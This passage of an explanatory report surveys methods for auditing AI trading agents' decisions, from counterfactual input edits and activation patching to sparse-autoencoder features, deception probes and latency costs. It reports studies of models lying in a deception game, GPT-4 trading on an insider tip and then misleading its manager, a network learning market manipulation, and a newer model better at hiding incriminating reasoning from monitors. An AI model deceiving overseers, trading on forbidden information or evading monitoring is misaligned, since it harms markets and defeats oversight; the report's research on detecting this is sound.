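The most direct test is to change the earnings themselves. The auditor edits the quarterly report so that profit rises by 12 percent, leaves the rest of the prompt alone, and lets the agent reason from the beginning.

*Profit Mirage* (2025) runs nearly this test on financial agents. In one case, it replaces the good news in Nvidia's results of 25 May 2022 with disappointing revenue and a cautious outlook, while keeping prices and technical indicators the same. In another, it reverses Tesla's price trend over five days in October 2022 and leaves the earnings news unchanged. Together, these changes can distinguish an agent that trades on earnings from one that trades on price trends but writes about earnings. Like interventional Shapley values, they can create unlikely combinations of inputs, such as bad results and a price that has not reacted.

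If the order changes, earnings were one of its causes, but there may have been others. The table shows two imaginary agents that both give weak earnings as their only reason.

| Earnings | Memo in the prompt | Agent that needs both reasons | Agent that needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | Sells | Sells |
| Strong | Yes | Holds | Sells |
| Weak | No | Holds | Sells |
| Strong | No | Holds | Holds |

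Two agents might each sell after seeing weak earnings and a memo, and cite only the earnings. The first sells only when it sees both, while the second sells when it sees either. If the auditor reverses the earnings, the first agent stops selling, so its rationale passes the test even though it omits the memo. The second agent still sells because of the memo, so its rationale looks false, although weak earnings alone would have been enough. Removing only the memo shows that the first agent depends on it, but wrongly suggests that the second doesn't use it. The auditor has to change both inputs at once to see what the second agent depends on.

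The new rationale is also evidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which covers general forecasting, proposes that faithful reasoning should visibly change whenever a change in the evidence moves the forecast a lot. If the trading agent holds after the reversal and writes that profit rose, its reasoning has changed along with its decision. If it still sells and now writes that investors had already expected the good results, the auditor should suspect that it is finding reasons for a sale it would make anyway.

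A single rerun can mislead, because these models also respond to changes that shouldn't matter. *FinForesight* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on financial forecasts. Rewording a question while keeping its meaning altered 17 to 24 percent of the predictions, and trivial changes to numbers, such as their units or decimal places, altered 7 to 9 percent. The average scores barely moved, so a firm that looked only at overall performance would miss these shifts in individual predictions.

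The auditor therefore needs repeated runs and a control. Suppose the agent sells in 18 of 20 runs with the original prompt, in 17 of 20 with a reworded prompt as the control, and in 5 of 20 with the earnings reversed. Rewording lowers the rate of selling by 5 percentage points, and reversing the earnings lowers it by 65. The standard error of each difference is 10 to 12 points, so chance could explain the effect of rewording, but the effect of reversing the earnings is far too large for that. Some trades must be made before this many runs can be completed.

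Other finance researchers delete the evidence instead of reversing it. *TRACE* (2026) predicts whether shares will rise or fall by following links between companies, events and news. Its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers deleted the cited news from more cases, and more slowly when they deleted a key link between companies or events. The news therefore mattered on average, but an average can't show that it mattered to a particular prediction.

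*Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) proposes a test for individual decisions by models that imitate investors. It divides the input into five groups: the investor's profile, long-term trading history, recent behaviour, current portfolio and market conditions. For each group g, it measures:

Δ_g = D(prediction with all inputs, prediction without g)

D is the distance between the two predictions. By this measure, an explanation that cites a group is faithful if removing the group changes the prediction. People judge separately whether the explanation is plausible. A trading firm could also look for causes that the rationale omits by removing each group in turn, including those the agent never mentioned. This method could not remove what the model learned in training, such as a general association between bad news and a fall in this company's shares.

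### Patching the activations

Editing a sentence changes both the text the model reads and its computation. Activation patching leaves the text unchanged and copies activations from one run of the model into another.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses activation patching on puzzles about invented names. For example, a puzzle might state that Velka's guard is Domi, that Domi's teacher is Rusk and that Tarn's teacher is Mell, then ask for the teacher of Velka's guard. The model writes "Domi" as its first step and answers "Rusk". In a second run, the researchers change the first fact so that the guard is Tarn, and save the activations at the place where the model writes "Tarn". They then rerun the original puzzle and insert those activations where the model writes "Domi". If the answer becomes "Mell", the model was using the guard's identity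 from the first step to reach its answer. Any other new answer means only that the patch disturbed the model.

For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, 76.9 percent of the patches produced the predicted answer, compared with about 11 percent when the researchers inserted the activations at random places. Patching the original fact in the prompt worked in 83 percent of cases, which is roughly the most the method could achieve. Most of the written steps therefore affected the model's answer.

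Editing the text of the same steps produced the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, probably because a model may reread the edited transcript. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at about 20 percentage points. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, patches worked for 68 percent of steps in two-step puzzles and 30 percent in six-step ones.

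Okcu and colleagues had much less success when they patched activations over the last 12 or so tokens before the forced move. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than a random pattern. Replacing all the activations in that stretch worked in 20.8 percent. These patches may have done so little because the model could still use the rest of the reasoning.

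To test the share sale with activation patching, an auditor would run the agent once with strong earnings, save the activations where it writes that profit rose, and insert them where it originally wrote that profit fell. If the agent now places the same order as in the strong-earnings run, the written step carried the earnings information into the decision. If it still sells, it may have used the quarterly report directly, or the auditor may have patched the wrong place. The firm must be able to change the model's activations, and nobody has shown that the test works as well on a long trading rationale as on a puzzle with one right answer.

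### Why these findings can all be true

Most answers stayed the same when Khanzadeh reversed a reasoning step, but most moves changed when Okcu and colleagues added a sentence. This is partly because Khanzadeh let the model continue reasoning, while Okcu and colleagues demanded a move at once. The tasks also differed. A model can answer a science question from memory, but it has to use the prompt and its own steps to determine who guards Velka. Reversing a step changed the answer most often on Khanzadeh's mathematics questions, which also require working out.

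A trade probably falls between these extremes. The agent has to read the earnings in the prompt, but its training may already influence how it judges the company, so results from only one kind of task are a poor guide to how strong the effect is in trading.

Wang's poker results fit as well. The agents acted on the decisions they wrote down, but Haiku's decisions often reflected a caution that was not in its stated rule. Written reasoning can influence an action and still omit one of its causes. In the table above, this happens with the agent that needs both reasons, because weak earnings and the memo both contributed to the sale but its written reason leaves out the memo.

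In an audit before the model acts, these tests are therefore better at showing that a written reason is false than that it is complete. If an auditor reverses the earnings several times and the order does not change, there are good grounds to distrust the rationale, provided that a test of both inputs together has ruled out a second sufficient cause. A change in the order confirms that the earnings were one cause, but the auditor still has to test for forbidden causes.

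### Models that reveal less in their reasoning

Some of these tests require the model to write down its reasons, and so does the simpler practice of reading that reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs. The paper behind that report, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warned that changes in training or further growth of the models might make this monitoring less effective.

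In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model at the time, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, not from ordinary use or trading. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It later found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

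Models may also write out less of their reasoning because they need less text to solve a task. The Russian outlet Инк reports an OpenAI study in which newer models increasingly solved hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. It adds that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one with short reasoning, and is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. A trading firm could choose the smaller model to make monitoring easier, if its trades would still be worthwhile after the added computing cost and delay.

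If an agent writes only "Sell 50,000", an auditor has no written step to replace or transplant. The auditor could still change the earnings or remove the memo, because those tests require only the prompt and the order. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

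## Reading a model's internal state

Even when a trading model writes only "Sell 50,000", it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce those words. These activations exist before the firm sends the order. A firm with access to its model's internals, for instance because it runs an open-weight model, can save the activations and search them for signs of what influenced the sale.

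### From activations to features

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, which each layer updates and passes to the next. The model has to represent far more concepts than it has numbers, so it spreads each concept, such as "credit risk" or "takeover", over many numbers, each of which also helps represent many other concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

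A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a paper on explaining features, gives the two steps:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations and z is the list of feature strengths. W_enc and b_enc are weights and offsets that the autoencoder learns, and f typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features as ĥ. Each column of W_dec is the pattern that one feature adds to the activations when active, which researchers call the feature's direction.

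Suppose a tiny model has two activations, and an autoencoder has learned three features: "oil prices" with direction (1, 0), "lawsuits" with direction (0, 1), and "credit risk" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The model reads a sentence about a missed loan payment, and its activations are (3, 4). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, so it gets 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. It then adds offsets of −4, −4 and 0, and replaces the negative result with zero. Only "credit risk" remains active, with a strength of 5. The decoder multiplies 5 by (0.6, 0.8) and recovers (3, 4). Someone who looked at the two activations separately might have thought the sentence was about oil and lawsuits.

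Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, as Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, explain:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second adds up the feature strengths, so it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a poorer reconstruction. The features don't capture whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, but the model can still use it, so a checker who reads only the features misses part of the model's state.

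### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the passages in which it is most active and having another language model describe what they have in common, which might give a label such as "references to London". Tatsat and Shater also describe a method in which researchers artificially boost a feature and ask the model itself what the feature represents.

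Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, worked in the opposite direction, from economic topics to features. They used Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, and a ready-made autoencoder with 131,072 features, many of which concern subjects such as cooking or sport. They chose 46 economic topics, such as leverage, monetary policy and risk aversion, and had a language model write sample texts about each. They then assigned features to the topics whose texts activated them most strongly and selectively. This left 7,278 labelled features, 5.6 percent of the total.

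A label is a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. A "credit risk" feature might also respond to the word "default" in a text about computer settings. The choice of topics also limits what an auditor can find. The 46 topics include mergers, governance and regulation, but not confidential or inside information. If a trading agent sold shares because of a leaked memo, an auditor using these labels might see "revenue growth" but no label for the inside information that makes the trade illegal.

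### Which features moved a forecast

Chen and colleagues gave the model *Wall Street Journal* articles and asked it whether each would raise or lower fourteen economic quantities, one at a time. One article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a large client for its fund-servicing business, and mentioned about 200 job cuts. When the researchers asked about the S&P 500 share index, the features that stood out concerned passive investing, equity markets and asset allocation. When they asked about employment, the strongest topic was human resources.

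An active feature may still have no effect on the answer, so the researchers also measured influence. They summarised the model's answer as ℓ, the logarithm of the odds it gave to an increase over a decrease. For each feature they then computed:

contribution = Σ (z × ∂ℓ/∂z)

The sum runs over the article's tokens, z is the feature's strength at a token, and ∂ℓ/∂z is the sensitivity of ℓ to small changes in that strength. Suppose a feature is active at only one token, with a strength of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.05. Its contribution is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so removing it would turn odds of 1.22 to 1 in favour of an increase into roughly even odds. This is an approximation because the sensitivity describes small changes, and removing a strong feature is a large change.

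Like an attribution, the result divides the answer into shares, but among concepts inside the model instead of among its inputs. For forecasts of business investment, corporate finance topics made up 61 percent of the total contributions. For the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, the largest shares were 31 percent for financial markets and 28 percent for macroeconomics. These percentages are shares of the labelled features' contributions only, and exclude the 94 percent of the dictionary that is unlabelled.

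The researchers also asked the model to choose the relevant topics and give them weights adding up to 100. They compared these weights with the average contributions from 2000 to 2021. The two were significantly correlated for ten of the fourteen quantities. For the other four, which included the three-month Treasury bill rate and the corporate bond rate, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's own explanations are unreliable guides to its reasoning.

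Some of the disagreement may come from the measurement. The researchers averaged the contributions within each month before discarding their signs. A topic that raised the forecast for half of a month's articles and lowered it by similar amounts for the other half would score close to zero, even if the model had correctly given it a high weight for every article. The study is stronger evidence that the two accounts differ than that the model's account is wrong.

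### Testing a feature by steering

Steering is the more direct test of whether a feature affects the output. The tester leaves the prompt alone and adds some of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is running:

r_steer = r + α × d

Here r is the original list of activations, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α weakens the feature. If the push changes the output, and a push of the same size in an unrelated direction does not, the feature can influence the output.

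Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and US government bonds. As they gradually strengthened a feature associated with caution, the probability of choosing the bonds rose smoothly. When they instead told the model in the prompt to be 10, 20 or 30 percent more risk-averse, the probability jumped. The prompt also changed features for other topics, in the worst case by about half as much as it changed the features for risk aversion.

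These side effects could produce wrong answers. In another test, the model chose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million, so risk aversion gave no reason to prefer the smaller one. Steering never changed the model's choice, but a strong enough instruction to be risk-averse made it pick the $7 million project. A firm that adds "be cautious" to an agent's prompt may also change decisions that shouldn't depend on caution.

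In an example from the 2008 crisis, the model predicted that bad news would raise the Treasury bill rate. Its stated reason was that frightened investors would buy Treasury bills, which is true but pushes the rate down. After the researchers strengthened a feature associated with quantitative easing (large bond purchases by a central bank), the model predicted a fall, and its explanation mentioned the central bank's response. Its predictions then closely tracked those of professional economists.

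This shows that the quantitative-easing feature can change the forecast, but not that its weakness caused the original mistake, since a strong enough push towards any reason for lower rates might have had the same effect. The researchers also knew which answer was right when they chose the feature. An auditor checking a proposed sale would learn more by weakening features that were active in the original run. If the agent still proposes to sell after the "weak earnings" feature is removed, the decision didn't depend on that feature, although a similar one may have taken its place.

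### Trading on labelled features

Tatsat and Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, present their paper as the first to use this kind of research into a model's inner workings in finance. They apply sparse autoencoders to Gemma for tasks that include trading strategies, sentiment analysis, and the detection of bias and invented facts. They point out that a feature's strength is a number, so analysts can use it in calculations.

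Chen and colleagues tested this on 2.1 million Reuters news alerts about US-listed companies, published overnight between 2015 and 2024. They recorded the strengths of the labelled features for each alert and used a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict whether the company's share price would rise. They refitted the regression every year on the previous four years of data. Each day, the simulated portfolio bought shares in the fifth of companies with the highest predictions and bet against the fifth with the lowest. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of regression to the model's ordinary activations, which have no labels.

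| Input to the regression | Sharpe ratio, companies weighted equally | Sharpe ratio, companies weighted by size | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 labelled features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

The Sharpe ratio divides a portfolio's average return by its volatility, so higher is better. All the ratios are much lower when large companies get more weight, which suggests that much of the profit came from small companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade.

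The row with ten features is the most interesting for an audit. The language model that reads the news is still a black box, but the prediction is a sum of ten terms, so a checker could see that most of today's forecast came from, say, a feature for monetary policy. The checker could calculate that contribution exactly, but wouldn't know for certain whether the feature's label was accurate or why the language model activated the feature for this alert. Using all 7,278 features gives better predictions, but that is more terms than anyone can judge.

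The ten-feature result probably overstates the method's performance a little. Chen and colleagues ranked the features once, across all the training periods together, and used the same ten in every year. A firm trading in 2019 couldn't have known which features would matter in later years' regressions. The test with all the labelled features doesn't have this problem, because it involved no such ranking.

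Steering one labelled feature also changed this model's trades. In a simpler strategy, the model classified each alert as good or bad news, and called 67.6 percent of them good. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment lowered that share to 58.4 percent and raised the portfolio's Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51. Telling the model in the prompt to be less optimistic made it call almost every alert bad news.

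### Active without effect, silent with effect

*Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives evidence against two conclusions an auditor would like to draw from features: that an active feature influenced the order and that an inactive one did not.

Researchers took documents based on the filings of twelve US companies and inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a large legal settlement or a limit in a loan agreement. They measured how much the paragraph raised the probability that a language model would recommend selling, compared with neutral paragraphs of the same length. They then surrounded the risk paragraph with more and more unrelated text. They also measured the strength of the model's features for loan, default and litigation risks, both in the risk paragraph and at the last token before the recommendation.

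| Length of document | Risk features at the paragraph, compared with neutral text | Risk features at the decision, compared with neutral text | Effect on probability of selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | About 60 times as strong | No detectable difference | +3.2 percentage points |
| 128,000 tokens | About 30 times as strong | No detectable difference | +0.4 points, within the noise |

In the long document, the risk features were strongly active where the model read the paragraph, and the model could state the facts correctly when asked, but the paragraph had almost no effect on its recommendation. An auditor who saw the features become active at a leaked memo could therefore be wrong to conclude that the memo caused the trade.

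In the short document, the paragraph clearly influenced the recommendation, but the risk features at the decision point looked the same as they did with a neutral paragraph. A second method, which translates activations into the words they most resemble, also found no difference there. An auditor who checked only the last token before the order would have missed the influence and might have approved a trade based on the memo.

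Liu and Liu then tested how the risk paragraph produced its effect. Their main model carries information forward through a running summary of fixed size and through attention, which retrieves information from individual earlier tokens. When they replaced the running summary with one from a document without the risk paragraph, about 65 percent of the effect disappeared, even though the paragraph was still available to attention. Putting the summary from a document with the risk paragraph into a neutral document without it produced 44 percent of the effect. Blocking all attention to the paragraph removed 44 to 48 percent. Blocking only the parts of the attention mechanism that focused on it most changed nothing, presumably because other parts could do the same work.

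The information therefore affected the decision by routes that the chosen features did not register at the decision point. Liu and Liu note that their null results apply only to the signals they tested. Their paper is a very preliminary draft, the interventions used a single model, and twelve companies is a small sample. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that information can affect a decision even when the features chosen to detect it don't register it.

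A feature can be inactive for other reasons while the model is using its concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists feature splitting and absorption among the known faults of sparse autoencoders. In splitting, one concept is divided among several narrower features. In absorption, a narrow feature activates instead of a broader one in some of the broader feature's cases. For example, a general feature for "confidential information" might stay inactive on a memo about profits because a feature for "internal earnings documents" covers it.

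To show that a trade didn't use the memo, an auditor would do better to remove the memo and rerun the agent than to rely on features. But features can suggest what to remove. If features for legal documents are unexpectedly active before a trade that the agent attributes to price trends, the auditor can look for a legal document to remove from the agent's inputs.

Liu and Liu also found a change in the workflow that made the model use what it had read. They had the model first extract the facts about the risk, then placed its answer just before the request for a recommendation. With this change, the effect at 128,000 tokens rose to 8.5 percentage points. An auditor can edit the extracted facts to see whether the model's order changes.

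### Networks trained on prices

Many trading models never read text, so their features are harder to label because there are no passages to compare for what they have in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) suggests that features in a network that processes market data in sequence may capture patterns over time or market regimes, such as calm and turbulent periods, instead of distinct verbal concepts.

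Han and Qu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns*, trained autoencoders directly on returns. Their data covered 433 cryptocurrencies from 2019 to 2024, and each autoencoder described a day's returns with 64 features. To test whether the features were real properties of the market, they trained the autoencoder five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another run. They scored the similarity of each pair from 0, for unrelated features, to 1, for features with the same or exactly opposite directions.

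The average similarity between features from different training runs was 0.13, compared with 0.12 for randomly generated features of the same shape. The best match among 3,200 pairs was only 0.23. Each run had learned an almost entirely different set of features, but the resulting portfolios behaved alike. In every run and every test period, they were less volatile than portfolios built with a standard statistical method.

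Suppose a firm has a rule to stop any trade driven mainly by feature 17, because that feature was active before past losses. After the next retraining, feature 17 would mean something else, and perhaps no feature would correspond to the old one. The firm would have to rebuild its rules after each retraining. Between retrainings, a fixed autoencoder still gives the same description of the same data, so some individual readings may still be useful. Han and Qu say that features could be meaningful within one run.

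Their test of automatic labels had a more worrying result. They had a language model name each feature from the cryptocurrencies that weighed most heavily in it, then name randomly generated features the same way. The model's average confidence was 0.82 for the real features and 0.81 for the random ones, and nearly all the labels in both sets were about momentum, volatility or liquidity. A list of sensible financial names is therefore no evidence that the features mean anything. Any firm that labels features automatically could easily run the same check.

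The 0.13 comes from autoencoders that modelled the market, so it doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' autoencoder, which described the activations of a language model. But Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs as a known problem for autoencoders in general.

An auditor may be able to read the internal state of a small enough network without an autoencoder. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a network that learned to manipulate prices in a simulated market. Its internal state each day consisted of eight numbers, and two combinations of them captured 97 percent of the variation over 2,000 simulated days. The first separated the phases when the network was building up its holding from those when it was selling. The second was high during wash trading, in which a trader trades with itself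 to make a market look busy, and low when the network was inactive.

Unlike an attribution, the network's state showed the current phase of the plan, and a checker could in principle read it before the next order. But the researchers relied on already knowing which phase each day belonged to when they interpreted the two numbers. To do the same, a firm would first need examples of its own program manipulating a market, and a real trading network is likely to keep far more than eight numbers.

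### Insider trading and features for deception

Off-the-shelf autoencoders have features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", which seem useful for catching an agent that hides its reasons. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested these features in a game that rewards lying. The model secretly plays the leader of one faction, and when the other players demand to know its side, telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

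In Gemma, most of the features labelled for deception did not activate during the lies, and only one, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The same features were also inactive on selected examples from the 2023 insider-trading simulation. The researchers then steered more than 100 deception-related features in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and it kept lying whether they strengthened or weakened them. Weakening a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for a topic but not for lying. Either the labels were wrong, or the model's lies depended on many features at once.

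The researchers got clearer results when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts based on the 2023 simulation and sorted the larger model's responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but did not execute it, and refusals, which were the majority. They then compared each feature's average strength in the trades with its average strength in the refusals. In a plot of the feature strengths, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

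The features that differed most included "quantity fields in structured data", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". Those would be active for any response that contains an order, even a legal one, so the clusters may reflect only the difference between trading and declining to trade. An auditor needs to separate trades that relied on the tip from trades that did not, and a useful test would compare the two among trades of the same size. DeLeeuw and colleagues also chose the most distinctive features on the same 149 prompts that they used to display the separation, so the study doesn't show how well those features would classify new cases. They describe their findings as preliminary and say that the separation is not yet a usable control.

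### Probes

A firm that knows what it wants to detect can skip the dictionary and train a probe for that one property. The researcher collects examples with and without the property, saves the model's activations for each, and fits a small classifier. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w contains one learned weight for each, and b is a learned offset. The function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s = w·x + b into a number p between 0 and 1. The probe raises a flag if p exceeds a threshold.

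With activations of (0.5, 2, −1), weights of (1, 0.8, 0.3) and an offset of −1, the score is 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.8, and p is 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this case, but 0.9 would not. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that the work informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini, which is good evidence that a company can read a model's activations in a live product. The error rates they publish come from test sets, not from live use.

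The simple linear probe did badly on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them belong to a forbidden memo. If each token in the memo scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.94, and the prompt looks harmless. The probe the researchers selected computes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest, which in this example would be 5.

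The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that received the same prompts and instructions to classify them.

| Type of prompt and error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
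| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

A better probe design solved the problem with long prompts without any long examples in training. It helped much less with attacks that are spread over several messages or disguised, and the language model missed only about half as many of these as the probe did. Trading has equivalents of both, since manipulation can extend over many orders and an agent's prompt can contain text that an outsider wrote to mislead it. A firm whose probe works well on short, typical prompts can't assume that it will work on unusual ones.

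The task is also easier than a trading audit because these probes detect what a user's request is about. A firm could use such a probe to detect that an agent's prompt contains a confidential memo, but the auditor wants to know whether the order relied on the memo. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network, and Liu and Liu's long documents show why.

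### Probes for lying

Researchers have also trained probes to detect deception. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) includes insider-trading transcripts, which makes it the closest published work to the agent with the memo. The trading in those transcripts is simulated.

*Did you lie?* (2026) compares that probe with a newer one and explains how researchers can obtain examples of lies. They tell a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They ask it which country a famous city is in, then ask, "did you lie in the last message?", and train the probe on its activations at the point where it answers yes or no. They keep only cases where the model knows the right answer, since a mistake is not a lie. They train a separate probe for every model, so a trading firm would probably need new probes whenever it changed or retrained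 its agent.

A model may represent lies about cities differently from lies about trades. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently, and so trains on a much wider range of falsehoods. It also reports mixed results from earlier comparisons between probes and monitors that read only the text. Probes did as well or better on several tasks, including detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. But in one study, an AI agent that audits other models did no better when it had access to a model's internals.

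Lie detection may also come too late for a pre-action audit. In the 2023 simulation, GPT-4 traded on the tip before it misled its manager, so even a perfect lie detector applied to its messages might have flagged nothing until the trade was done. Trading on a leaked memo is not itself a lie, so an agent that openly reasoned "the memo says profits will fall, so sell" would pass an honesty test.

A firm would need a probe to detect when a trading agent uses forbidden information. It could get training examples by running the agent on many prompts with and without a confidential memo, and labelling the memo as used when it changes the agent's order. Cases where the order stays the same would be labelled as unused, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the memo. Some of those labels would be wrong, because the agent may have used the memo but had another sufficient reason to place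 the same order. The firm would also have to test the probe on kinds of memo that were not in its training data.

Nobody appears to have published a test of such a probe, or of any other, on a model that trades in a live market.

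## How much time an explanation takes, and how much a trade allows

Auditing a trade before it happens adds to latency, the time between receiving information and sending the order. A probe adds very little, but testing a written reason can mean running the model dozens of times. Whether a firm has time for either depends on the trade.

### From nanoseconds to days

Market makers have the least time. When the price of an index future jumps, their quotes on related shares are briefly out of date, so other firms race to trade at the old prices while the market makers race to cancel their quotes. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races in nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they identified the losers of each race as well as the winner.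 The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). An audit lasting one millisecond would have taken at least 100 times that margin.

Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives times for its derivatives exchange, Eurex, on a day in February 2025. The exchange's own equipment accounts for at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between sending market data and receiving an order in response. In the most active products, around ten firms responded in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own systems added less than 43. The research firm Celent reports that Mosaic Finance, which was in dispute with Eurex, claimed the fastest firms had cut their reaction times from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years. Mosaic offered this as a sign that someone was gaming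 the system, so it is not a neutral measurement.

The fastest firms use FPGAs, chips whose circuits a firm can configure for one task. Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp explain in *Nanosecond Microstructure* that these chips check only simple conditions, such as a price or size threshold, and that firms using software aim for single-digit microseconds. A person can read a rule that simple and approve it before the market opens, but nobody can review each order at these speeds.

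Some of these orders start before the firm has the information that would justify them. Deutsche Börse describes firms that begin sending an order as the first bits of a market-data message arrive, up to 100 nanoseconds before the price and quantity do. If the message is uninteresting, the firm can redirect the outgoing order to an address where the exchange discards it. The firm can stop an order this way at the last moment, but it must base that decision on only a few bits of the incoming message.

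An execution algorithm has more time, and the amount varies within a single trade. The algorithm in the first section split a purchase of 150,000 shares into 300 child orders, or one every 102 seconds over a trading day of eight and a half hours. But a good price for one child order may last only a moment. The cryptocurrency program that Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk studied forecasts prices three seconds ahead, so an explanation for one of its orders would have to arrive well within that time.

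Portfolio forecasts usually allow much more time. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in trading, gives horizons from less than a day to a month for forecasting returns from text. News tends to matter at the shorter end, while managers' comments on an earnings call can matter for days. A fund trading on an earnings call could spend minutes on each explanation.

Language-model agents are slow to begin with. The agent in *AllPath* tests its rules every 15 to 60 minutes, and Yu and colleagues' agents traded once a day. The fastest agents discussed below take about 0.4 seconds to decide.

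### What a second costs

The signal half-life is the time in which half of a forecast's expected profit disappears. If a forecast is worth g basis points when the model makes it, and its half-life is h, then after a delay t it is worth g × 2^(−t/h). The delay has cost the firm the rest:

cost of delay = g × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

The table applies this to the second section's proposed sale of 50,000 shares, which was worth $2 million and had an expected gain of 6 basis points. It shows how many of those basis points the firm loses by waiting for an explanation.

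| Signal half-life | Wait of 1 millisecond | Wait of 1 second | Wait of 30 seconds | Wait of 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 seconds | Under 0.001 | 0.40 | 5.25 | 5.99 |
| 10 minutes | Under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| One trading day (6.5 hours) | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.016 |

A one-second explanation costs 0.40 basis points, or $80, if the trade's gain has a half-life of ten seconds. It costs 4 cents if the half-life is one trading day, and the whole gain if the half-life is one millisecond.

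Solving the formula for t shows that a firm can wait at most 7.4 percent of the half-life if it is to keep 95 percent of the gain. An explanation that takes one second therefore needs a half-life of at least 14 seconds, one that takes 30 seconds needs about 7 minutes, and one that takes 90 seconds needs about 20 minutes. The delay includes the time the checker takes. If a person spends two minutes reading the explanation and the half-life is ten minutes, the firm loses 0.78 of the 6 basis points.

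Trading costs make the loss more serious. If the sale costs 2 basis points to execute, the firm expects to keep only 4, and losing 0.40 takes a tenth of that expected profit. The firm has to recover this loss through the bad trades the audit stops. If the audit stops one trade in a hundred, the firm breaks even when that trade would have lost about 40 basis points.

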